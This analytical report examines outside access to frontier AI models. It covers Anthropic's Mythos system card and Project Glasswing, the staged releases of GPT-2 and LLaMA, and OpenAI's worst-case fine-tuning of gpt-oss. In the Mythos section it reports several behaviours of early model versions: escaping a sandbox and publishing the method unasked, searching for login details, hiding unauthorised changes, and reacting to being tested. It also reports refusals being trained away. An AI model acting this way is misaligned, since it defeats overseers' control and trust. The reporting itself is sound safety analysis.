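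Thorough audits can still fail if the auditor has a reason to please the client. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud its auditors failed to stop, as a warning about audit firms that earn most of their income from a few large clients. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor. The proposal requires less at AAL-1, the level companies are most likely to adopt first.

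### Studying the weights without taking a copy

Companies have reason to worry about deeper access, since an evaluator could leak a trade secret, lose a password or misuse a model that does not refuse requests. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rated such risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They held three workshops and drew on 39 experts.

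Permission to change a model's internals was rated the most dangerous kind of access, because someone could plant a backdoor or remove the safeguards. Permission to read the internals carries a high risk of theft and accidental exposure. Even ordinary prompting carries a medium risk of theft, since a rival could train a copycat model on the answers. The ratings are expert judgements, and most of the incidents that Hurel and colleagues cite did not involve evaluators. In one, attackers stole login tokens from a chatbot supplier and used them to take data from companies' Salesforce accounts. Google, which has an interest in how much access evaluators get, supported the project.

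Giving an evaluator a copy of the weights carries the greatest risk of a leak, as happened with Meta's LLaMA model in 2023. But evaluators can study weights without having a copy. The developer can offer white-box tools through an API, so that the measurements and any extra training run on its own servers. It can also let evaluators work in a no-export environment, where they can analyse the weights but can't move them out. A secure enclave gives more protection, because it is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. The developer puts in the model, the evaluator puts in the tests, and only the agreed results come out.

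Limiting how much data can leave such an environment protects model weights well because they are so large. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per number. If the environment released at most one gigabyte of results a day, smuggling the weights out would take more than two years. The limit does little to protect small secrets, such as a working jailbreak or a filter's threshold, which fit in an email. For those, companies have to rely on vetting, contracts and telling as few people as possible. API access can also leak information, since researchers have worked out parts of a commercial model's design from the word probabilities its API returned.

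Other industries manage similar risks. During a merger, a "clean team" may read the other company's confidential records but stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Security is therefore a better reason to control deep access than to refuse it. The strongest technical controls still need work. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, tested secure enclaves with Anthropic and the UK AISI, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

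Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) that evaluators also need privacy. A company that sees the test questions could train its next model to refuse or fail them, making the model look safer than it is. SecureBio guards against this by keeping some questions to itself and giving companies only overall scores. An enclave could also hide the questions during the test.

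This protection conflicts with another RUSI recommendation. To prevent theft, Hurel and colleagues want evaluators' sessions logged and reviewed, but the logs could reveal the questions to the company. An independent body could keep the logs and open them only if someone suspected a breach, provided the company and the evaluator both trusted it.

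## Claude Mythos: a detailed card and access for approved users

An outside organisation may have access to an unreleased model and still be unable to judge it. In April 2026 Anthropic let about 50 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with exceptional hacking skills, to find flaws in important software. It kept the model from everyone else but described it in its *System Card* (2026) of more than 240 pages.

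### A card without a public release

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview was the first Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't offering for general sale. Mythos Preview could find unreported flaws in major operating systems and browsers and write working attacks on them. In one test, Anthropic gave it 50 kinds of crash from an old version of Firefox, with some of the browser's protections removed, and told it to turn them into an attack. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, so Anthropic removed them and ran the test again. Mythos Preview still beat earlier models. It could exploit four different flaws, while Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, could exploit only one, and only unreliably.

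Outside testers, whom the card does not name, tried an early version. It completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but failed in a simulation of industrial equipment. In May, Anthropic reported that the UK AISI had found Mythos Preview to be the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. Readers can't tell whether one of these was the simulation the early version had failed. If it was, the card understated what the model could do, although Anthropic warned in it that the results were a lower bound.

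Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for severe risks, did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview from general release. Under the policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from known and new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models, and automated research, but not from cyberattacks by customers, which were the main reason for the restriction. The decision to restrict the model was cautious, but it gives outsiders little assurance that Anthropic will be as cautious with the next one.

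The card's most valuable disclosures are about the model's use inside Anthropic, which outsiders could hardly have learned about otherwise. Staff began using an early version on February 24, six weeks before the card appeared, after a 24-hour safety review. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a sandbox, a sealed-off computer, and send the researcher a message. It did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Other early versions searched for login details or hid changes they had no permission to make. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, and the worst all involved early versions. It admits that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them.

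Elsewhere, the card gives conclusions without the evidence. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of research progress into one. By Anthropic's own index of test results, its models improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before in the period leading up to Mythos Preview. Based on interviews with the people involved, Anthropic attributes this acceleration to human researchers, but it concedes that it can't support the claim publicly because the details are sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information. Staff also estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculates that this less than doubles overall progress, partly because research also needs computing power. Both conclusions may be right, but an expert with only the card can't check them.

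### Project Glasswing

Approved users got access through Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

The terms limited partners to cybersecurity work. Automated monitors looked for misuse, but Anthropic chose not to block the requests they flagged, because defenders often need to do things that look like attacks. Preventing misuse therefore depended mainly on choosing trustworthy partners and watching what they did.

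Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Anthropic withheld most of the details because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers.

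It gave a fuller breakdown for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read.

| Stage | Flaws of high or critical severity |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Real and correctly rated high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
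| Known to be repaired | 75 |

The model was usually right that a flaw existed, but it overrated the severity of about 31% of the real ones. Anthropic does not explain how its partners counted their 10,000 serious flaws. If they relied on similar unchecked ratings, the true number could be closer to 6,000.

Repairs came much more slowly, with only 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported known to be fixed. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counts 97 repairs for 1,596 reported flaws, apparently of every severity. Many of the reports were recent, and some repairs go unannounced, but several maintainers told Anthropic that they were overstretched, and some asked it to slow down. The head start that defenders need depends on how quickly people can repair flaws, which the card could not have shown because its tests measured how well the model finds and exploits them.

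### One model, several permissions

On June 9 Anthropic launched the next model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners, was the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

Customers of either version send their requests to servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners, and never receive the weights. The versions differ in the software around the model. If an ordinary user asks Fable 5 to write an attack, a classifier flags the request, a weaker model called Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, and the user gets a notice. The stronger model answers such requests from approved accounts. Because the permission is tied to the account, Anthropic can withdraw access at any time, as it did for every customer when a US government order temporarily required it.

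On June 2, a week before the launch, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a public release. On June 9 it described its safeguards as ready. Testers offered rewards for breaking them had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many kinds of request. However, the UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic must have been testing for some time by June 2, so its earlier statement may have been cautious, but outsiders could not see why its assessment had changed.

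The public version also limited legitimate users. Anthropic estimated that its classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions, but this average understates the effect on biologists, because most requests about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model. By November the filters had become less intrusive. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, but the drop in blocks can't establish that by itself, because a filter that missed more attacks would also block less.

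Access to Mythos widened too. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.2.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks | What applicants must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals with a paid account | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming that a flaw is real | Identity or business registration, and a description of their security work |
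| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Writing attack code and carrying out authorised attacks | Also a record of security testing or similar proof, and tighter security |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Also authority to test such systems; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

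A lone researcher and a team testing a power grid can both use Mythos 5.2, but with different safeguards. A separate programme relaxes the biology safeguards for life scientists. "Mythos" no longer refers to a single level of authorisation, so an outsider who hears that a company has access still needs to know which tier it is in.

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within two days. It checks applicants' identities more directly than their safety practices, because organisations only have to attest to measures such as staff background checks. Under the October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic also considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police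 customers.

Every tier bans activities such as extortion and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic normally keeps records of use to look for violations. If it finds any, it may narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion", but users keep any attack code they already have.

Claude Enterprise customers outside the verification programme can have Mythos scan their code through a product called Claude Security, but they can't direct the model themselves. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* explains that they get only certain outputs, such as a description of a flaw or a patch for it. These limits make misuse harder, but they also make the product almost useless for studying the model.

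### Customers are not evaluators

Even customers with fuller access see only part of what an evaluator needs. Help Net Security quotes Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead as saying that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery results of Mythos 5.1 in successive scans of Firefox. This is good evidence that the model is skilled at finding bugs, because Mozilla knows its own code and can check every reported flaw. But the scans did not test the model's knowledge of viruses or the strength of Fable's filters.

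The terms of access reinforce this difference. By default, verified users may work only on their own organisation's systems, and their biology safeguards stay on. Approval doesn't entitle them to Anthropic's internal test records or a version without any safeguards. They have no duty to publish what they find, and customers who depend on Mythos have a reason not to annoy Anthropic. In June Anthropic named safety testers among the groups it wanted to add to Glasswing, but none of the three current tiers is designed for people whose job is to test Claude itself.

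Separately, Anthropic uses outside evaluators. METR and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested Mythos Preview before its release. METR, the UK AISI and a group called Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox on more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used login details or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. A defender could have used Mythos 5 all summer to find bugs without noticing this tendency. The later models' improvement may be smaller than it looks, because Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did.

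### The argument over a head start

Anthropic says it chose a few users first because the same skill helps people repair software and attack it. In early June it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and feared that some would release them without adequate safeguards. Early access would let defenders fix the most important flaws before then. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the 150 or so organisations it was then adding could affect more than 100 million people.

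The prediction about rivals has held up well. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity in September, and GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, has been catching up in cyber capability. The independent developer Simon Willison also accepted the argument at the time, agreeing in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that the software industry needed time to prepare.

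But a head start also favours whoever receives it. Early access for Apple or the Linux Foundation is easy to defend because their repairs protect everyone who uses their software. When a security company gets a better tool than its competitors, more of the benefit goes to the company itself. The launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell access to Claude through their clouds. Anthropic has since moved existing Glasswing members into the highest tier without making them reapply for current models. Opening the lower tiers to other applicants has reduced the first partners' advantage, but only after they had used Mythos for months.

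Anthropic also decides nearly everything else, including when the safeguards are good enough and what the public learns about them. The US government helps choose the most trusted users, which is a partial check on Anthropic, though not a public one. Outsiders can use a long card to criticise such decisions, but they have no part in making them.

Outsiders could object to some of Fable 5's restrictions only because Anthropic had disclosed them in the model's card, and they did so after the model was already in use. The day after the launch, Willison (2026) highlighted a passage, found by Jonathon Ready, in which Anthropic disclosed measures to stop the model from helping people develop advanced AI. Users would not know when these measures took effect. Willison also quoted the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who objected that Anthropic would keep advancing while holding others back, increasing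 the imbalance of power. Howard argued that a company that wants AI to slow down should also keep its own staff from using its best model for that work. On June 11 Anthropic amended its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, calling the measures it had originally described an "initial version".

### OpenAI's verified defenders

OpenAI took a similar approach on April 30, when it restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to verified defenders (AppSec Santa, 2026). AppSec Santa also quotes a TechCrunch headline about OpenAI's earlier criticism of Anthropic for limiting Mythos. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, George Liu, who joined OpenAI's programme and applied to Anthropic's, finds the two programmes similar.

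Both companies check applicants' identity and work, but these only roughly indicate what applicants intend to do. AppSec Santa describes a researcher who was blocked by Anthropic's safeguards in the morning and had an application approved that afternoon. Quick approval helps defenders who are responding to an attack, but it leaves little time to check whether an applicant is honest.

The companies differed more in timing. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for two months while it built stronger filters, and then released a successor. OpenAI released Astra to the public as soon as it announced the Critical rating, with strict limits for ordinary users and wider permissions for vetted ones. Anthropic's approach gave defenders longer to prepare, while OpenAI's gave the public immediate access to the model's other skills. Which approach was safer depends largely on how well each company's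 filters worked, and outsiders have limited evidence of that.

Outsiders can't easily compare the restricted models either. *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists scores of 76.3% for Anthropic's model and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test. According to a footnote, the two companies' scores come from different sets of tasks, so the 15-point gap may reflect the tasks as much as the models.

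## GPT-2 and LLaMA: giving weights to chosen recipients

OpenAI gave the weights of GPT-2 to selected outsiders in 2019, and Meta did the same with LLaMA in 2023, unlike Anthropic with Mythos. Both models are far weaker than today's, and the dangers people feared from them are now mostly of historical interest. The arrangements still matter because they tested whether a developer can share a model with some outsiders and keep it from everyone else.

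### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

GPT-2 was a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but withheld the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or flood social media with abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives OpenAI's own account of what followed. The company released four versions, from smallest to largest, as measured by the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights).

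| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper on the model |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, and a simple detector of machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | The first version of its report |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a stronger detector |

OpenAI could not undo any of these steps, but trouble with a small version would have been a reason to hold back the next one. The method's weakness is that a small version may not reveal what a larger one can do. The sample texts helped because outsiders could study the largest model's writing six months before they could download it. OpenAI also gave four institutions early access. They received the model itself under a legal agreement, a secure connection for generating text, or both, but OpenAI did not specify which institution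 had which.

Cornell University studied whether readers believed fake news written by GPT-2. Readers found hand-picked articles from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions the figure was about 75%, statistically similar to that for real New York Times articles. A second study, without hand-picking, found that credibility differed less between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million versions. This was useful to know before the largest version was released in November, because it suggested that this release would add less danger than the previous one.

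The Cornell team needed only text from the models, but the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism had to retrain GPT-2, because prompting the original model could not have produced its findings. The center used four collections of extremist writing, including the manifestos of white supremacist killers and speeches by the leader of Islamic State. It then generated about 50 texts from each retrained model, all starting with the same words about the greatest danger facing the world. The models quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources and mostly kept to the ideology. GROVER, an existing detector, did much worse on their output than on ordinary GPT-2 text, though the sample was small.

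The other partners were the University of Oregon, which was designing prompts to expose bias, and the University of Texas at Austin, which was studying how well software could detect GPT-2's text after retraining. The November report includes results only from Cornell and Middlebury.

OpenAI's own assessment was cautiously favourable. Its staff monitored public forums and found discussion of misuse, but very few explicit plans and no direct misuse. The company admitted that it could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals this way. Its new detector recognised text from the largest model with about 95% accuracy. Withholding the model had also become less useful, because others could build their own. A student in Munich dropped his plan to publish a replica after talking to other researchers, but a group at Brown University published a similar model in August.

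The Middlebury results conflicted with the other evidence, and OpenAI had no settled method for weighing the two. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that weighing harms and benefits before publication was difficult and that developers urgently needed a framework for doing so. Outsiders can therefore see what evidence OpenAI had in November, but they can't tell what evidence would have stopped the release.

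### LLaMA: a week of controlled access

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) argued that too few researchers had full access to large models, and that this was slowing work on bias, toxic output and misinformation. Academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories could apply for the weights through a link in the research paper. Meta decided case by case, and successful applicants could download them under a licence for noncommercial research.

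The LLaMA models were unusually good for their size. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, reported that the 13-billion-parameter version ran on a single graphics processor and, on most tests, beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which was more than ten times larger. Training the 65-billion-parameter version took 2,048 processors about three weeks, or roughly a million processor-hours. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 130 gigabytes, which fits on a USB stick.

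On March 3, a week after applications opened, a torrent of LLaMA appeared on the message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. A torrent lets people download a file from one another's computers, so there is no central copy to delete. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described the release as the first leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model to the public. Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. It also had the code-hosting site GitHub take down a copy on copyright grounds.

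In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They accepted that full access allows research that is harder to do on closed systems, but thought Meta should have foreseen the leak. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered giving access through an API or a restricted environment on its own computers instead.

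The senators also criticised LLaMA's model card and paper, which contained little about testing or preventing abuse apart from measurements of bias. They asked whether Meta could publish something like GPT-4's system card. The complaint was fair, because a card written for researchers gives the public very little information about what happens if the model leaks. Their evidence of danger was weaker, because it included an example that a fraudster could easily write without a language model. In that example, LLaMA wrote a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, which ChatGPT refused to do.

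Meta responded to the failure of selective sharing by releasing Llama 2 more widely on July 18, with weights free for commercial use as well as research. Meta (2023) argued that openness was safer because more people could find and fix problems. It also took more precautions than it had in February, training the chat versions for safety, paying outsiders to attack them, and publishing a list of prohibited uses.

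Meta has since decided model by model whether to publish weights. Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was its first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) reports that Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October, a few days after announcing two newer models that it kept closed. The company appears to have stopped giving weights only to chosen recipients, as it did with LLaMA.

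### The chance of at least one leak

Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019 that each additional partner makes a leak or hack more likely. A simple calculation shows how fast the risk can grow. Suppose that each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, and that one recipient's leak makes another's neither more nor less likely. The chance that a single recipient keeps the weights safe is 0.99, so the chance that all *n* recipients do is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

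1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five recipients, 39% with 50, and more than 99% with 500. To reduce the risk for 50 recipients to 5%, each would need to have about a 0.1% chance of leaking.

The 1% figure is invented, and the formula assumes that leaks by different recipients are independent. If 50 laboratories all kept their copies with the same cloud company, and the only danger was a 1% chance of a break-in there, the overall chance of a leak would be 1%, not 39%. But the true figure could also be higher than the formula gives, because one recipient may be a laboratory where 20 people can copy the file. A leaker is also harder to identify among 500 recipients than among five, which may make people less careful.

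The few real cases don't establish a rate either, but they show that leaks happen quickly. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) adds the case of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI first offered on its own servers, planning to release the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days. A developer loses the time it had set aside for testing between release stages when this happens.

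A developer can avoid multiplying the risk this way by having researchers work in an environment that doesn't let them export the weights, which leaves one place to protect instead of 50.

### Choosing recipients and binding them

OpenAI shared GPT-2 with only four carefully chosen institutions, after long negotiations with each. Meta received more than 100,000 requests for LLaMA. At ten minutes per request, one person would have needed about eight years to check them all, so a company that wants to give access to everyone with a good reason can't look at each applicant very closely. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once for several models, as some genetic databases do. This would save work, but one mistaken approval would then expose several models.

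Limiting release to a few recipients also excludes most qualified people. A small university might struggle to accept OpenAI's terms, which capped the company's liability but not the partner's. A copy of the weights also doesn't help a researcher who can't run the model. *Beyond Release* distinguishes between making a model available and making it accessible, which also requires hardware, money and skill. LLaMA's smaller versions needed less hardware, which made them accessible to many laboratories but also made the leaked copy useful to many people who had not been approved to receive it.

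Hardware is still an obstacle. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that it can run on two top-end Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would need about 1.6 terabytes, so a researcher with this equipment has to use a compressed version. Compression can make a model perform worse, in which case testing the compressed version would understate the danger.

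Recipients may also depend on the developer that chose them. OpenAI's partners had to report on their work every four weeks and submit any manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds, a narrower veto than the one METR accepted for GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, but OpenAI itself judged what was unsafe. Researchers from Cornell and Middlebury also co-wrote the report in which OpenAI explained its release. There is no sign that this softened their findings, since OpenAI printed Middlebury's worrying results at length, but co-writing the report makes them less independent than an outside auditor would be.

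*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access after publishing unflattering findings, and the board could pick people likely to use the model in a wide range of ways. The board would make the choice fairer but would not make the copies harder to leak.

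Contracts can discourage leaks but can't reverse them. OpenAI's agreement barred partners from passing the model on, and either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice, but ending it would not have deleted the partner's copy. The LLaMA licence could still deter a company from building a product on the leaked weights, because a company can be identified and has assets to lose, but it gives anonymous downloaders little to fear.

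### Two proposals for graded release

In the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that developers open a model only as far as they can show that doing so is safe. Most models could remain open. If a leading model exceeds set safety thresholds but would clearly benefit science, only researchers with checked credentials could download it, under security standards like those of dbGaP and UK Biobank, two repositories of medical and genetic data. Other researchers could experiment in a sandbox without handling the weights. The model would be released more widely once credible evidence showed that its risks could be managed.

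For the riskiest models that researchers may still download, the proposal resembles what Meta did with LLaMA. The added security standards would help, but by the calculation above, even 50 fairly reliable laboratories may be too many. The proposal would be safer if it kept the most dangerous models in the sandbox and allowed downloads only of the milder ones, although some experiments would then be harder. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that licences are difficult to enforce, and cite allegations that Meta's later models were used for Chinese military purposes despite a ban in the licence terms.

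Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want regulators or another independent body to sort AI systems into three tiers.

| Tier | Purpose | Who may use it | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learning about AI | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
| 2 | Research and development | Registered users, with stricter checks for stronger systems | Open, or for approved recipients only |
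| 3 | The most capable systems | Vetted organisations, with records of use | Not publicly downloadable |

The body would rate each system on its capability, autonomy, possible consequences in its field, and intended use and proven safety. The highest rating would decide the tier. A teaching assistant meant for schools would belong in Tier 1 by its purpose, but if it could act for long periods without supervision, its autonomy could put it in Tier 3. A system may go up a tier until its developer has shown that it is safe.

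Under these rules the largest LLaMA model would probably have been in Tier 3, because it was competitive with the best models of its day. Researchers would have used it through a service that keeps records and can cut off their access, so they could not have leaked its weights. The smaller versions might have been in Tier 2, where approved researchers may download weights, and the leak could have happened as it did.

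The safety rule might have moved those versions up to Tier 3 as well, but it is hard to apply consistently. Toh and Jain allow a system to be moved up if someone has shown that its safeguards can be removed. They cite a study in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200. If removable safeguards are enough to put a model in a higher tier, very few Tier 2 models could keep their weights open, although Toh and Jain want many of them to. Worst-case testing is a better criterion because it measures how much harm the model could do once the safeguards are gone.

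GPT-2 raises the question of how a model moves to a lower tier. In February 2019 it was close to the best of its kind. By November similar models were public, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for releasing the largest version. None of the four ratings directly measures what is already available elsewhere. Toh and Jain define Tier 3 as "at or near the frontier", so a model might drop out of it as stronger ones appear, but they don't explain when this would happen or who would have to request it.

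Neither proposal sets numerical thresholds. Özcan and colleagues leave them to government AI institutes, and Toh and Jain mostly rely on those that companies and regulators already use. Kembery and colleagues recommend that companies publish their criteria for widening access, narrowing it and not releasing a model at all. OpenAI could have done this in February 2019, for example by stating how poorly detectors would have to perform on retrained versions for it to withhold the next size. Criteria for narrowing access would have been useless once GPT-2 was public.

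## gpt-oss: testing the worst case before an open release

In August 2025, almost six years after the last GPT-2 release, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The larger model has 117 billion parameters, compressed so that it can run on a single high-end graphics processor.

One of OpenAI's tests shows why the card for an open-weight model has to cover more than the released version. On long questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the released gpt-oss-120b refused to answer and scored 0%. After OpenAI trained the refusals away, the model scored 62.5%. A card with only the first score would have been accurate, but readers would have learned almost nothing from it about what a terrorist could do with the downloaded model.

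OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), points out that the reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 estimated harm from how often the released model refused unsafe requests. It proposes worst-case testing instead, in which the developer acts as an attacker, makes its own model as dangerous as it can, and measures the result before deciding whether to release it.

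### Playing the attacker

The imagined attacker has machine-learning skills, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI's team first rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general ability. They then trained one version further in biology, with access to web search, and another in hacking. OpenAI has not released either. The team left out AI self-improvement, the third danger the company tracks, because they thought the model was far from a worrying level and unlikely to reach one with a little extra training.

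They compared the biology version with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's hosted model o3. They used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get from a hosted model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

| Biology test | gpt-oss as released | gpt-oss after retraining | Best other open-weight model | o3 without refusals | Human experts |
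|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 68.0% | 75.7% | 74.6% (Kimi K2) | 76.9% | 80% |
| Long questions on making a biological threat | 0% | 71.5% | 76.8% (Qwen 3) | 72.0% | 20% |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 26.5% | 28.2% | 23.8% (DeepSeek) | 39.2% | 54% |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 23.0% | 25.7% | 18.4% (DeepSeek) | 32.2% | 36.4% |

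Retraining greatly improved gpt-oss's performance where the model had refused, and modestly improved it elsewhere. The retrained model still fell short of the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory work, even though the team had added training material for that skill.

OpenAI calculated the human scores in different ways, so they need careful reading. On the practical-knowledge test, 80% is the score for the answers that experts chose most often. An expert who did better than four-fifths of the group scored 63%, and OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that every model it tested beat that. So whether gpt-oss is "below expert level" on this test depends on which human score the reader uses. The study's text puts the retrained model one point ahead of o3 on the test, but its chart puts it 1.2 points behind.

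The results of SecureBio's four biology tests were less reassuring. On average, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than a DeepSeek model with web search.

As a precaution, OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. But gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without halving those datasets. Cutting back the data had no visible effect on these tests. Outsiders could not have learned this from a model card that only listed the precaution, and they might have trusted it.

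Retraining improved gpt-oss's cybersecurity performance very little. The version retrained for hacking scored three points below o3 on professional-level puzzles from hacking contests, and its gain over the released model was within the margin of error. In five simulated networks that require an attacker to chain several steps together, every model scored 0% without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so the retraining had no refusals to remove.

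A real attacker can keep trying, however. Wallace and colleagues estimated the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts as

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>, where *m* = *k*<sup>*α*</sup>.

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and *α* shows how much new attempts resemble old ones. Suppose *p* is 5%. If the attempts are independent, *α* is 1 and the attacker needs about 27 for a 75% chance of success. If the model tends to repeat its mistakes and *α* is 0.5, the attacker needs about 730. For gpt-oss on the professional puzzles, Wallace and colleagues put the number at 367. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably attract attention long before then.

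The term "worst case" slightly overstates what the team tested. The team used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and did not put back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Many of the hacking failures also came from general problems, such as mismanaging time or stopping too soon, and better software around the model may correct some of them. The tests therefore estimate what a capable attacker could have done in mid-2025, but people can go on improving a downloaded model for years.

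### From the scores to the release

OpenAI's argument for release had two parts, the first of which was about absolute risk, the total danger the model poses. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability in biology and cybersecurity, and gpt-oss did no better than o3 on most tests. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field even after retraining.

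The second part assessed marginal risk, the danger gpt-oss would add beyond that of models people could already download. On most biology tests, OpenAI found an existing open-weight model that scored close to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. They say their results contributed to the release decision, which was also based on threat models, safeguards and other evidence.

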